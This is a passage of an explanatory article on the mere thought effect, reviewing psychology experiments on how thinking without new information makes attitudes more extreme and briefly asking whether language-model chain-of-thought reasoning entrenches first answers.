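# How thinking alone makes opinions more extreme, in people and in language models

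## What it means for thought alone to strengthen an opinion

Thought-induced polarization, or the mere thought effect, is the tendency of a person's opinion to become more extreme, in the direction it already leaned, after the person thinks about the subject without getting new information. Psychologists have studied it since 1973, when Sadler and Tesser compared people who thought about a pleasant or an unpleasant stranger with people who were distracted by another task. In the 2020s a related question has come up about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model writes out more reasoning before it answers, does the extra reasoning correct its first answer or reinforce it?

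Suppose a student reads a card with a few adjectives describing a man he has never met, and rates the man +3 on a scale from -7 ("dislike strongly") to +7 ("like strongly"). He hands the card back and spends ninety seconds thinking about what sort of person the man is and what other people would make of him. He gets no new information, but when he rates the man again, he gives him +4.

Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, had 64 psychology students rate 30 descriptions of invented people. For each student, the experimenters picked out four people the student had rated moderately, two at +3 or +4 and two at -3 or -4. Half the students then thought about each of these people for ninety seconds. The other half, the distraction control, spent the ninety seconds on a general-knowledge quiz, which was there only to stop them thinking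 about the person. After thought, 52 per cent of the ratings had become more extreme in their initial direction, compared with 39 per cent after distraction, so the effect of thought is the difference of 13 percentage points. The control is essential because about four ratings in ten became more extreme even when students had no opportunity to think. For the same reason, our student's step from +3 to +4 is, on its own, very weak evidence that thought strengthened the opinion.

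In this literature, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something, from strongly unfavourable to strongly favourable. *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) uses the psychologist Russell Fazio's slightly more technical definition, in which an attitude is a link in memory between an object and an evaluation. The paper measures extremity as the distance between a rating and the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint of the student's scale is 0, so +3 and -3 are equally extreme.

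Polarization needs direction as well as distance. Write a₀ for the first rating and a₁ for the second, with the midpoint at 0. The attitude has polarized if

sign(a₀) × (a₁ − a₀) > 0,

that is, if the favourable rating went up or the unfavourable one went down. Someone who goes from +3 to -5 has become more extreme (3 points from neutral, then 5) but has changed his mind, and nobody would want to count him. A person who starts at 0 has no initial direction to move in, so the definition does not cover him either. It also matters whether a study reports how often attitudes polarize or how far they move. Tesser and Cowan's 52 per cent is a frequency, in which a move from +3 to +4 counts the same as a move from +3 to +7. They preferred it to an average because one or two people who swing hard the wrong way can swamp an average.

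Thought alone does not necessarily make an attitude more extreme. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023) had students read an interview with a politician and then told them whether she shared their politics. The students rated how much they liked her and how much they wished to like her. They then went back over their earlier thoughts about her, with nothing new to read, and rated her again. How much they wished to like her predicted how their rating changed. A person can therefore think their way towards an opinion they would rather hold, which may lie on the other side of neutral from the one they started with. Experiments have to determine whether thinking without new information usually polarizes attitudes.

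### Other things called polarization

Psychologists and political scientists use "polarization" in several senses, and three of them are easy to mistake for the one meant here.

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge new evidence more leniently when it supports what one already believes. In the standard example, a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 48 Stanford students read two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by about 3 points on a scale from -8 to 8, while opponents rated the other study higher by about 2 points. The students also reported that reading both studies had hardened their views. Unlike in the case of the stranger on the card, people here receive new evidence, and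 the bias lies in how they weigh it.

The evidence for lenient grading is solid. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online and got much the same ratings. It is less certain that the students' opinions hardened, because all the students in 1979 saw the same pair of studies, with no comparison group, and estimated for themselves how far they had moved. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they had read, so a person can rate a study poorly and still learn from it.

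The mere thought effect is harder to separate from polarization after mixed evidence than the definitions suggest. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence does occur but is infrequent. (Kuhn and Lao did not count people who began neutral and ended with a moderate view, a change they preferred to call articulating a position.) Their data also suggested that attitudes changed mainly because people engaged with the topic, and that the new evidence had little effect. If so, some of the hardening that psychologists have attributed to biased reading is the mere thought effect.

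Group polarization requires other people. After a like-minded group discusses an issue, its position tends to become more extreme in the direction the group already leaned. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* (Smith, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of racially prejudiced schoolchildren who became more prejudiced after discussing their views together. In such a discussion, each child hears new arguments and learns what the others approve of, and either could change the child's opinion without any private reflection. The student with the card has neither influence. Because the solitary effect doesn't depend on a group, it also interests people who study radicalization. *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Lu, 2015) starts from "lone wolf" attackers with no substantial tie to a terrorist organization and asks how someone might reach an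 extreme position unaided. That question motivated Lu's study, but a 13-point gap in ratings of imaginary strangers doesn't show that thinking alone leads people to violence.

Finally, in the sense most newspaper readers know, polarization means that two camps in a population drift apart, as supporters and opponents of Brexit did. Smith and colleagues argue that group polarization on each side can produce this. In their example, four people mildly for something and four mildly against it talk and end up as two separate clusters. But camps can also drift apart in other ways. If moderates leave both parties, the parties' averages move apart although nobody has changed their mind. Attitudes can also polarize without any camps forming, as when everyone in a population starts out mildly in favour of something and comes to favour it strongly by thinking about it.

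### More extreme is not less accurate

Writers on this subject often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that solitary thought makes attitudes more extreme. The stronger claim is that solitary reasoning strengthens a person's first intuition (the answer or evaluation they have before deliberate reasoning begins), even when that intuition is wrong.

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, are the best-known source for something like the ambitious claim. In their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments between people. They write that when people apply reasoning to an intuitive conclusion, "it tends to rationalize" that conclusion rather than correct it, though they grant that reasoning sometimes corrects mistakes. They attribute this tendency to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or produce support for what one already believes.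 They cite the experiments on mere thought as part of their evidence, and suggest that people asked to think about something they already like or dislike reflect less on the thing than on how to defend their attitude.

That may be true, but the experiments with strangers can't establish it, because the man on Tesser and Cowan's card does not exist. No fact determines whether he deserves +3 or +4, so the students whose ratings became more extreme can't be called wrong about him.

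Where a fact does exist, moving outward can be an improvement. Suppose a woman looks at the sky and puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent. She then thinks for a minute, recalls what similar mornings have turned into, and says 80 per cent. She has learned nothing new and her opinion has become more extreme. Was that a mistake? It depends on how often it rains on such days. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), where lower is better. If it rains on a share p of such days and she always says q, her average score is

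(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change the second term, which depends only on the weather. If p is 0.85, raising her forecast from 60 to 80 per cent lowers her average from 0.19 to 0.13, so the minute of thought made her a better forecaster. If p is 0.55, the same change raises her average from 0.25 to 0.31 and makes her a worse one. Her thinking and the shift in her forecast are the same in both cases, so we need the weather records to tell which one occurred.

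Reasoning can also fail without making an opinion more extreme. Suppose a quiz asks whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone picks India, thinks of a reason or two, and stays with India, exactly as sure as before. His reasoning has failed, but any measure of extremity would show no change.

The rain example is about calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person who says "80 per cent sure" a hundred times is right about eighty times. More confidence is a fault only if it exceeds accuracy. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues that used questions like the one about the Sabines. People who had to give reasons for their answer did no better or worse than people who gave no reasons, but those who had to give reasons against it were much less overconfident. This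 experiment is closer to the ambitious claim than anything about likeable strangers, because its questions have right answers.

A last term, belief entrenchment, joins the two claims. It is a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already leaned, whatever the evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a pattern over many cases because in any single case it is hard to tell a justified move towards one's prior view from a biased one. Such a pattern shows an error, since a thinker who could foresee that reflection would take her from 60 to 80 per cent should have said 80 at the start. It does not by itself show which figure was wrong, because she may have been too timid at first and right in the end.

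### The same question about language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model itself has written. A model that first writes out the steps of a sum can therefore build on them when it gives the total. The intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. At first, users got it mostly by asking, with an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, typically by rewarding them when their final answer is right. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens of intermediate text that a model may or must produce. It can be a few hundred or many thousands, and an experimenter can vary it as easily as Tesser and Cowan could have changed their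 ninety-second thinking period.

A person thinking about a question and a language model writing out a chain of thought can both start with an initial answer, reason further without new outside information, and reach a later answer that can be compared with the first. He and colleagues treat a chain of thought as a process of changing one's beliefs, much as when a person reasons at length about a problem. They take the opening of the model's output as the earlier belief and its end as the later one. They use "belief" loosely, for what the model's text expresses, and leave open whether a model believes anything. They have a second model read the text and rate how strongly it favors an answer, rather than rely on the first model's own report of its confidence, because such reports are often poorly calibrated.

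Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, applied an experimental design from the psychology of attitudes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and found that its evaluation of him then shifted towards the side it had argued. The shift was considerably larger when they gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write, as theories of cognitive consistency predict for people. Writing an essay for a prescribed side is not free thought, so this result is at most related to the mere thought effect, and Lehr and colleagues leave open how closely the model's behaviour reflects human attitude change.

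People go on thinking whether or not anyone asks them to, so Tesser and Cowan needed a quiz to keep half their students occupied. A model, by contrast, does no reasoning between prompts, so an experimenter can get an answer without reasoning by telling it to reply at once, then ask the same question again and allow more reasoning.

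## Experiments that compare thinking with distraction

Most of the early evidence for the mere thought effect comes from experiments designed like Tesser and Cowan's. Each participant rates something, such as a person, a political issue or a picture. They then spend a minute or two either thinking about it or doing a distracting task, and rate it again. The experimenter compares how often, or how far, the ratings in each group moved away from the midpoint.

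Tesser and Cowan used strangers whom the students had rated moderately, because a rating that starts at +7 on a scale that stops at +7 cannot become more extreme. They also balanced liked and disliked strangers, in case ninety seconds of reflection merely put students in a more generous mood. That would move ratings of the liked strangers away from neutral and ratings of the disliked ones toward it, and the two would roughly cancel out in a count of moves away from neutral. Thought in fact had about the same effect on both kinds of stranger.

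The comparison group deals with everything that happens to a rating simply because a person gives it twice. People are inconsistent. They use a scale a little differently the second time, and a first rating may have been a slip. These things happen to thinkers and quiz-takers alike. Call their average effect on outward movement r, and let t be whatever thinking adds and d whatever the quiz adds. The thinkers then move by r + t and the distracted group by r + d, so the difference between them is

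(r + t) − (r + d) = t − d.

The subtraction removes r but not d. If a quiz makes a fresh impression fade, d is negative, and the two groups will differ even if thinking has no effect.

Tesser and Cowan acknowledged in a footnote that distraction might make people lose some of the thoughts that supported their first rating, so that their attitude moves back towards neutral. They answered that earlier studies of memory suggest people more readily forget whatever does not fit their overall evaluation. That is a fair reply to the worry about which thoughts people lose, but it does less to address the possibility that the whole impression weakens. A student who has just worked through a page of general-knowledge questions may remember the man on the card less vividly and choose a more cautious rating.

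Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing two groups that both think, but for different lengths of time or under different conditions. Neither group takes a quiz, so d doesn't affect the comparison. A few early experiments did this, and they are better evidence about thought itself than experiments with the standard design.

Even with a perfect control, we would not know which part of thinking changes the attitude. Someone who thinks for ninety seconds about a man he dislikes will probably tell himself several times that he dislikes him. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that this silent repetition could be enough to strengthen the attitude, even if the person thought of nothing new about the man.

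### The partner who paid compliments

Sadler and Tesser had participants listen to a recording of a likeable or dislikeable person they took to be their partner in the experiment. According to Gladding's *Structure on Attitude Polarization* (2008), the likeable partner complimented the participant and the dislikeable one criticized them. Some participants then thought about the partner while the experimenters distracted the others. Afterwards, the participants who had thought about the partner liked the likeable one more than the distracted participants did, and disliked the dislikeable one more.

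Ford (2007), in *Attitude Change and Need for Cognition*, describes participants rating their partner before and after the interval, whereas Gladding mentions only the comparison at the end. If participants were randomly assigned to think or be distracted, a final comparison is enough to show that the two groups' opinions diverged. But a first rating is needed to tell whether the thinkers' opinions became more extreme or the distracted participants' opinions became more moderate.

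Sadler and Tesser also asked people to write down their thoughts about the partner and mark each one positive, neutral or negative. Thinkers listed more thoughts that agreed with their attitude (positive ones about the likeable partner, negative ones about the dislikeable partner) than distracted participants did. The two groups listed about the same number of thoughts that went against it, so thinking had added supporting thoughts without reducing doubts.

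This observation led Tesser to propose that thinking produces new beliefs that agree with the existing evaluation, and that these beliefs then make the evaluation more extreme. The lists are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the longer list could be a result of the stronger attitude rather than its cause. A person who has come to dislike someone more, for whatever reason, will find more bad things to write about him.

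A partner who has just criticized the participant is also a special case, because the participant has a personal grievance. Most people know from experience that going over an insult keeps them angry and that doing something else calms them down. Thinking does affect the attitude here, but distraction very plausibly has an effect of its own. Strangers described on a card provoke no such grievance, so they make a better test of the effect of thinking.

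### Thirty seconds or three minutes

If thinking makes attitudes more extreme, thinking for longer should have a bigger effect. *Some effects of time and thought on attitude polarization* (Tesser and Conlee, 1975) reports three experiments, with a total of 211 students, that varied thinking time from about 30 to 180 seconds. The attitude objects included political and social issues and newspaper-style photographs. In all three experiments, students who had more time polarized more. But only one experiment showed more polarization in students who thought about the object than in students who did not.

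Later summaries often omit that second result. Tesser and Cowan, writing in the same year, cite the experiments as showing that polarization became steadily more likely the longer people thought. Gladding describes a steady increase from 30 to 90 seconds and a larger one from 90 to 180. Lu cites the paper for extending the effect to social and political issues. A reader of any of these summaries would assume that thinkers had polarized more than non-thinkers throughout.

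The omission matters because each of the two results affects how we should interpret the other. Taken alone, the effect of time is the better evidence, since comparing short and long spells of thought doesn't depend on how a quiz affects people. But if attitudes become more extreme over time, and thinkers do not reliably differ from non-thinkers, time may matter for some reason other than thought. An impression might settle with time, or a student who has waited three minutes to give a second rating might feel that it ought to differ from the first. The students who were not supposed to think may also have done so anyway, particularly about political issues on which they already had plenty to say. In that case the experiments lacked a proper comparison group, and we can learn little about thought from the missing difference.

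The interval from 90 to 180 seconds is 50% longer than the interval from 30 to 90 seconds, so attitudes that became more extreme at a constant rate would move 50% further in the second interval. The larger increase after 90 seconds would suggest that the change speeds up with more thinking only if it were more than 50% larger than the earlier increase.

According to Gladding, two later studies by Christopher Leone, from 1989 and 1994, reproduced Tesser and Conlee's finding about the effect of time. In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) refer to repeated demonstrations that more opportunity for thought makes attitudes more extreme. They treat this as established and try to explain it with a theory about people's confidence in their thoughts.

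### Four adjectives or eight

Tesser and Cowan designed their experiment to find out why thought polarizes attitudes. They reasoned that one belief about a person usually implies others. A man who is warm and honest is probably generous too, and someone who thinks about him will add "generous" to what they believe about him. Each addition has to fit everything already known about him. When a description has eight adjectives instead of four, fewer additions fit, and those that do are more likely to repeat something already in the description. Tesser and Cowan therefore predicted that thought would have a larger effect on attitudes towards a stranger described in four adjectives than towards one described in eight.

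The researchers built the descriptions using the psychologist Norman Anderson's published ratings of how likeable people find 555 personality adjectives. They made two decks of 30 cards, one with four adjectives on each card and the other with eight. In both decks, half the strangers were likeable on average and half were not. Each student saw only one deck.

Before each period of thought or distraction, the experimenter gave the student the card again and asked them to form an overall impression of the person. In the thought condition, the experimenter also suggested what to think about during the ninety seconds, including what characteristics the person would have. These instructions invited students to go beyond the information on the card, which is what the theory assumed they would do.

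After the second rating, the student wrote down any thoughts about the person, marked each as positive, negative or neutral, and went on to the next card. At the end, the experimenters asked the students what they thought the study was about. None guessed correctly, which makes it less likely that they made their ratings more extreme to please the experimenters.

The overall gap of 13 percentage points amounts to only 17 ratings, or about one more polarized rating for every two students. Each condition had 32 students who rated four strangers apiece, which gave 128 ratings. After thought, 67 of the 128 polarized (52.3 per cent), compared with 50 after distraction (39.1 per cent).

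That difference was only just statistically significant. The test statistic was F = 4.02, and with this many students it needed to be about 4.01 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Tesser and Cowan had also chosen to count polarized ratings rather than average the movement, partly because preliminary analyses of the same data had shown the count to be more sensitive. A result so close to the threshold is not very reassuring when the measure was chosen this way.

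The narrow margin also helps explain Tesser and Conlee's mixed results. If the true effect of thought is exactly as large as the one Tesser and Cowan observed, an identical repeat of their experiment would land above the threshold only about half the time, because their result landed right on it. Tesser and Conlee's experiments were about the same size, averaging about 70 students each. If each had a similar chance of success, one success in three is unremarkable, and it fits a modest real effect about as well as it fits no effect.

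The number of adjectives made a clearer difference. With four adjectives, thinkers polarized significantly more often than distracted students (F = 10.05), but with eight there was virtually no difference between them. The effect of thought therefore depended significantly on the number of adjectives (F = 6.14). The averages in the table below have the same pattern. Positive numbers show movement outward, and negative numbers show movement back towards neutral or past it.

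| Average movement, in scale points | After thought | After distraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adjectives | +0.53 | −0.34 | 0.87 |
| Eight adjectives | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

With four adjectives, thinkers' ratings became about half a point more extreme, and distracted students' ratings became about a third of a point less extreme. The problem of d arises here too. If ratings would otherwise have stayed the same, the quiz caused about two-fifths of the 0.87-point gap. If ratings tend to become slightly less extreme the second time, as they did in both groups with eight adjectives, thought caused more than the remaining three-fifths. A third group that rated the same stranger again immediately, with no quiz and no time to think, would have helped to separate the effect of thought from that of the quiz.

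The quiz is a less likely explanation for the interaction itself. Reducing the number of adjectives from eight to four changed the thinkers' average by 0.655 of a point and the distracted students' average by 0.215 in the opposite direction. Most of the pattern therefore comes from the people who were thinking, as Tesser and Cowan's theory requires. Their direct comparison of four adjectives with eight among thinkers alone was weaker, and was not significant at the 5 per cent level (F = 3.37).

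Neither thought nor the number of adjectives had any detectable effect on how many thoughts the students listed, whether the researchers counted all the thoughts, the positive or negative ones, or those that agreed or disagreed with the first attitude. If thinkers polarize because they produce more supporting beliefs, they should have listed more of them, especially about strangers described with four adjectives. Two years earlier, Sadler and Tesser had found a difference on a similar measure.

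Tesser and Cowan gave reasons to doubt the measure rather than the theory. They thought it very unlikely that a student who had read eight adjectives would have no more beliefs about a stranger than one who had read four, yet the lists showed no difference there either. The students also had unlimited time to write, so they could include ideas that came to them after the second rating. Many reported that writing the list had changed how they felt, more so if they had spent the previous ninety seconds on a quiz. The distracted students may therefore have done their thinking later, while writing the list.

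This last suggestion is plausible and would have been easy to check. If the distracted students caught up on their thinking while writing the list, their attitudes should have become more extreme too. A third rating after the list would have shown this, but the students didn't give one. The pattern in the ratings and the students' later reports of their own thinking support the theory, but the one direct count of thoughts showed no difference between the groups. Tesser and Cowan called the theory "tenable" and asked for more research.

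The column of differences shows that knowing eight adjectives about a person was enough to remove the effect, which is also puzzling because people know far more than that about their friends, or about abortion. If extra knowledge always left less room for thought to change an opinion, the effect would hardly exist outside the laboratory. But later experiments on schemas, a person's organized knowledge about a kind of thing, often found more polarization among people with more knowledge to draw on.

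### Paintings, politics and reasons to think

By the mid-1980s researchers had studied how thought affects opinions on many subjects. Besides partners, strangers, social issues and news photographs, Ford's review includes fashion, football and capital punishment, and Lu's adds paintings, risky actions and the participants themselves. Lu presents all of these as extensions of Sadler and Tesser's discovery, but the study of risky actions dates from 1966, seven years before that discovery. The list mixes experiments designed to compare thought with distraction and older work that later authors reinterpreted, so its length is only a rough guide to how well established the effect is.

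The most useful of these experiments used paintings. According to Gladding, Tesser (1976) had people evaluate pictures of paintings and then assigned each person to one of three groups. One group thought about the paintings with the pictures still in the room, another thought about them after the pictures were gone, and the third did something distracting. Attitudes polarized most among people who thought without the pictures, less among those who thought with the pictures present, and least among those who were distracted.

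Neither thinking group took the quiz, so distraction cannot explain the difference between them. Tesser's explanation was that seeing an object limits how far thinking can exaggerate it. Someone who remembers a painting as garish can come to remember it as even more garish, but if he is looking at it, he can see that most of it is grey. Psychologists in this field call the visible object a "reality constraint", and Gladding lists several later experiments with the same result. People with a picture in front of them may simply have spent more of the time looking and less of it thinking. Either way, conditions in Tesser and Cowan's experiment were unusually favourable for polarization, because the student had handed back his card and was thinking about a man who did not exist.

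The kind of thinking people do also matters. Gladding reports a 1978 experiment by Tesser, Leone and Clary on the fear of speaking in public. Some participants thought about public speaking, while others had to concentrate on their fears and explain them. Those who explained their fears were less afraid when they gave a short speech than either those who had only thought about speaking or a control group. Asking people to examine where a feeling comes from seems to work against the effect of dwelling on it.

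All these experiments controlled how much people thought, either by setting a time or by giving an instruction. Outside the laboratory, people think about a subject because they have some reason to. Jellison and Mills (1969) studied this motivation four years before Sadler and Tesser's experiment. A stronger motive should lead to more thought, and so to more extreme opinions, but this is harder to test than the effect of thinking time. Telling people that they will have to state their views in public gives them a reason to think, but also a reason to settle on views that others will approve of. Lu's review cites experiments in which the attitudes of an audience, or the prospect of having to defend an opinion, weakened polarization.

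In *Dependence and thought as determinants of interpersonal hostility*, Tesser and Johnson (1974) assumed that people think a good deal about someone they depend on. If so, people who have to depend on someone they dislike should come to dislike him more, especially when they have plenty of opportunity to think. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the reverse. It holds that people are uncomfortable when their attitudes clash with their situation, and adjust their attitudes to fit. If they need someone they dislike, the easiest way to relieve that discomfort is to decide that he isn't so bad.

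The results did not fully agree with either prediction, though Tesser and Johnson judged that thought explained them better than dissonance did. A year later, Tesser and Cowan cited this study and Sadler and Tesser's as showing that thought polarizes attitudes towards other people, without mentioning that this study's results were mixed. Tesser and Conlee's three experiments were also cited in a way that made the evidence look clearer than it did in the original paper.

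### Less than a point, after less than three minutes

The effect in these experiments is small. In the four-adjective condition, which suited thought best, Tesser and Cowan's thinkers ended up 0.87 of a point more extreme than the distracted students on a scale with 14 steps from end to end, or about 6 per cent of its length. Averaged over both decks, the difference is 0.43 of a point, or about 3 per cent. The student in the opening example, who raised his rating from +3 to +4, moved about twice as far as the average thinker in the four-adjective group. An average can hide a few people who moved a long way, but the count of ratings does not suggest that thinking changed the ratings of many students who would otherwise have kept them the same. A later study, *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change*, also found signs that the effect is limited in strength and generality.

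A small effect could still matter if it kept growing, because people spend much longer than ninety seconds thinking about subjects they care about. But it cannot keep growing at the rate Tesser and Cowan measured. At 0.87 of a point every ninety seconds, half an hour of thought would move an attitude by 17 points, which is more than the full length of the scale. The effect must level off eventually, and experiments that stop at three minutes cannot show when. Tesser and Cowan took the second rating each time as soon as the ninety seconds were over, and explained the study to the students before they left, so they did not measure whether anyone still held the more extreme opinion the next day.

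## Experiments on what thinkers know, value and trust

Tesser's 1978 review of the early experiments explained why thought should make an attitude more extreme, and the explanation gave later researchers a way to predict when it wouldn't. According to Lu's summary, people who think about something come up with new thoughts that fit their first evaluation of it, and they reinterpret, suppress or forget thoughts that don't fit. In Ford's two-stage account, thinking first brings a person's beliefs into agreement about whether the thing is good or bad, and the person's feelings then follow the beliefs.

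In Ford's example, an experimenter describes a group of people as warm, intelligent and hard-working, and a participant who thinks about them adds that they are probably also kind. The experimenter then mentions that they are selfish. The participant can decide that "selfish" means absorbed in their work and fond of getting credit for it, or discard the word because it doesn't match the rest.

The invented numbers in this table illustrate how such changes could add up. A woman has just met a new colleague and has six thoughts about him, four favourable and two unfavourable (he is blunt, and he was late).

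| What she does | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms a first impression | 4 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Adds that he is probably generous and good at his job | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| Decides that "blunt" really means honest | 7 | 1 | 6 | 88% |
| Forgets that he was late | 7 | 0 | 7 | 100% |

She has learned nothing new about him. Reinterpreting a thought changes the difference by two, because it moves a mark from one column to the other, whereas adding or forgetting a thought changes it by only one. Ambiguous facts should therefore help an attitude to polarize. Tesser and Cowan found this in a second experiment, published in 1977. According to Lu, thought had a larger effect when the information that clashed with the first impression was ambiguous.

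Lu concedes that the mechanism, a change in the tally of thoughts, is difficult to measure directly. When researchers asked people to list their thoughts, Sadler and Tesser found more supporting thoughts after time spent thinking, but Tesser and Cowan found no difference. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Experimenters change something that should make supporting thoughts easier or harder to produce, then see whether attitudes change accordingly.

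### Fashion, football and organized knowledge

Thinking about a stranger made students' impressions more extreme when they had read four adjectives describing the person but not when they had read eight, which suggests that knowing less leaves more room for new thoughts. In Tesser's account, these thoughts come from a schema, which Ford also calls a "naïve theory" of the thing being thought about. Someone with a theory of what politicians are like can infer a lot about a new one from two facts, and can use the theory to decide which awkward facts to explain away. Without a theory, they may run out of new thoughts within ten seconds.

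Tesser and Leone (1977) tested this idea with fashion and football. According to Lu, thinking made women's attitudes more extreme towards women's fashion items but not towards football topics, and men showed the opposite pattern. This result rules out the explanations that one sex polarizes more in general or that one subject is easier to hold extreme views about, but it doesn't show that knowledge was responsible. People who know a lot about football usually care about it too, so they may have spent the time thinking about it while the others let their minds wander. The experimenters could not randomly assign who knew about football, so they could not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of interest.

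Lu cites Chaiken and Yates's (1985) study of capital punishment among those in which people with more complex schemas polarized more, while Ford cites it as evidence that thinkers make their beliefs consistent with one another. Complexity and consistency are different properties of a person's knowledge. Someone with a dozen conflicting beliefs about the death penalty may have knowledge just as complex as someone whose dozen beliefs all support it, but thinking about the death penalty is less likely to lead the first person to a string of supporting thoughts.

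Linville (1982) challenged the link between complexity and polarization. As Lu reports it, her work showed that people with simpler schemas sometimes have the more extreme attitudes. A little arithmetic shows how both results could be right. Suppose each thought counts as +1 or −1. A person starts with one favourable thought and knows enough to come up with n more. Let ρ be the correlation between each new thought and the first. If ρ is 1, every new thought agrees with the first, and if ρ is 0, a new thought is as likely to disagree as to agree. Each new thought then adds ρ on average, so the expected total is

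1 + nρ,

and the expected average per thought is

(1 + nρ) / (1 + n).

With four new thoughts and no correlation, the total stays at 1 and the average falls from 1 to 0.2. A person whose attitude follows the average becomes more moderate the more she knows, which is Linville's pattern. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the total rises to 4.6 and the average falls only to 0.92. A person whose attitude follows the total then becomes much more extreme, and this effect grows with how much she knows.

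Millar and Tesser (1986) reconciled the findings in much this way. In their studies, according to Lu, people with complex schemas polarized more only when they were highly committed to the schema, because commitment made its different dimensions correlate strongly. For example, a devoted supporter of a football club may think the manager, the defence and the new stadium are all splendid. A neutral analyst who knows just as much may rate the manager highly and the defence poorly, so an hour's thought about the club could leave her attitude unchanged. If this is right, the women in Tesser and Leone's experiment may have polarized on fashion because they were committed to their views about it as well as informed.

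Tesser's mechanism also has a gap. If a person's attitude follows the average of her thoughts, extra thoughts exactly as favourable as the first ones can't make it more extreme. She would have to lose some contrary thoughts, or come up with new ones more extreme than those she began with.

People may also draw on different knowledge about the same object in different situations. Ford describes a 1978 experiment by Tesser and Danheiser in which some participants expected to cooperate with a partner and others expected to compete. Those who expected to cooperate rated the partner more favourably, whether the partner was likeable or dislikeable. Tesser's explanation was that people who expect to cooperate "tune in" a favourable schema. If that is right, thinking about a disliked future teammate could make a person's opinion of him milder.

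In a similar experiment, Ford had students read information about a group and then think about the group under the name "freedom fighters" or "rebel insurgents". The information either suited the name or did not, and attitudes were more polarized when it did. Ford acknowledged that the experiment did not check whether the names had worked as intended or directly measure anyone's schema, so the result fits the theory but does not test its central step.

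*Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) reports a result that fits the schema explanation less well. In this online experiment on attitudes to alcohol and non-organic food, some participants did a task before the thinking period that was meant to activate their schema of the subject. If schemas supply supporting thoughts, the task should have strengthened the effect. On simple one-question ratings, thinking instead polarized the attitudes of women who had not done the task and depolarized the attitudes of women who had, moving them back towards neutral or past it. Thinking had little effect on men. Min could not tell whether this was a real interaction or an accident of sampling or measurement. The 204 participants were spread over at least eight groups, an average of no more than about 25 per group, and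 patterns that appear in only one sex are easy to find by chance in groups of that size.

### Objects in view and values in conflict

Tesser's mechanism requires some freedom to add and remove thoughts, so anything that limits this freedom should weaken the effect. In the 1976 experiment with paintings, people who could still see the picture did polarize less than people who thought about it from memory. However, Abeywickrama (2020), in *Pro-attitudinal advocacy, depolarization, and communicative intentions*, notes that thinking without the picture produced more polarization only among women, so the evidence from the paintings is narrower than most accounts suggest.

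Leone, Taylor and Adams (1991) also found that the presence of the object weakened the effect, most of all for dogmatic people. Dogmatic people, in the sense that Ford takes from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, keep their beliefs isolated from ideas that might threaten them. Leone had already found in 1989 that they were more likely than others to polarize when given more opportunity to think. It is encouraging that the object influenced them, since they might have been expected to ignore it. Perhaps their attitudes moved further when the object was absent because so little in their own thinking held them back.

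Tesser's mechanism also applies to careful, open-minded people. Lu reports that in a 1996 study by Leone, people high in objectivism, the tendency to base one's judgments on evidence and reason rather than intuition, were more likely to polarize after thinking. A person who insists on having reasons for an opinion may look for them, and supporting reasons are the easiest to find.

Liberman and Chaiken (1991) found that thinking polarized attitudes less when people held conflicting values about the subject. Suppose a man mildly favours security cameras in his street because he values safety, but he also values privacy. When he thinks about burglars, he comes up with reasons for the cameras, and when he thinks about his neighbours watching him come home, he comes up with reasons against. He can't easily dismiss the reasons against, because they follow from something he cares about. In the arithmetic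 above, his thoughts have a correlation near zero.

Conflict of this kind may also make the effect of thought harder to measure. Lu cites other experiments in which evaluations were less stable over time when favourable and unfavourable associations both came easily to mind. The man with the cameras might give different ratings from one day to the next, depending on which value he thought of first. A study would then need more people, or repeated ratings, to detect any steady effect of thought.

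In all these experiments, the constraint weakened polarization. Pfeiffer, Deval and Silvera (2019) looked for a way to reverse it in *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency*. They found that thinking made people's attitudes more extreme when they had heard about the subject from a credible source, but less extreme when the source was less credible. This is consistent with Tesser's mechanism if people who start to think about a dubious message soon think of reasons to doubt it, which undermine their supporting thoughts. In their other two experiments, Pfeiffer and colleagues found that the effect also depended on people's need for cognitive closure, a desire to reach a firm answer and be done with the question.

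Asking people to explain themselves has a similar effect, as in the 1978 experiment on fear of public speaking, but here too the result depends on what people know. Abeywickrama describes a 1989 study by Wilson and colleagues in which participants analysed why they liked or disliked political candidates. Only those who knew little about the candidates shifted towards the reasons they had just given. The knowledgeable participants may have had stronger attitudes, or they may have already understood their reasons so well that they learned nothing new by writing them down. The study could not establish which explanation was correct.

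### People who enjoy thinking

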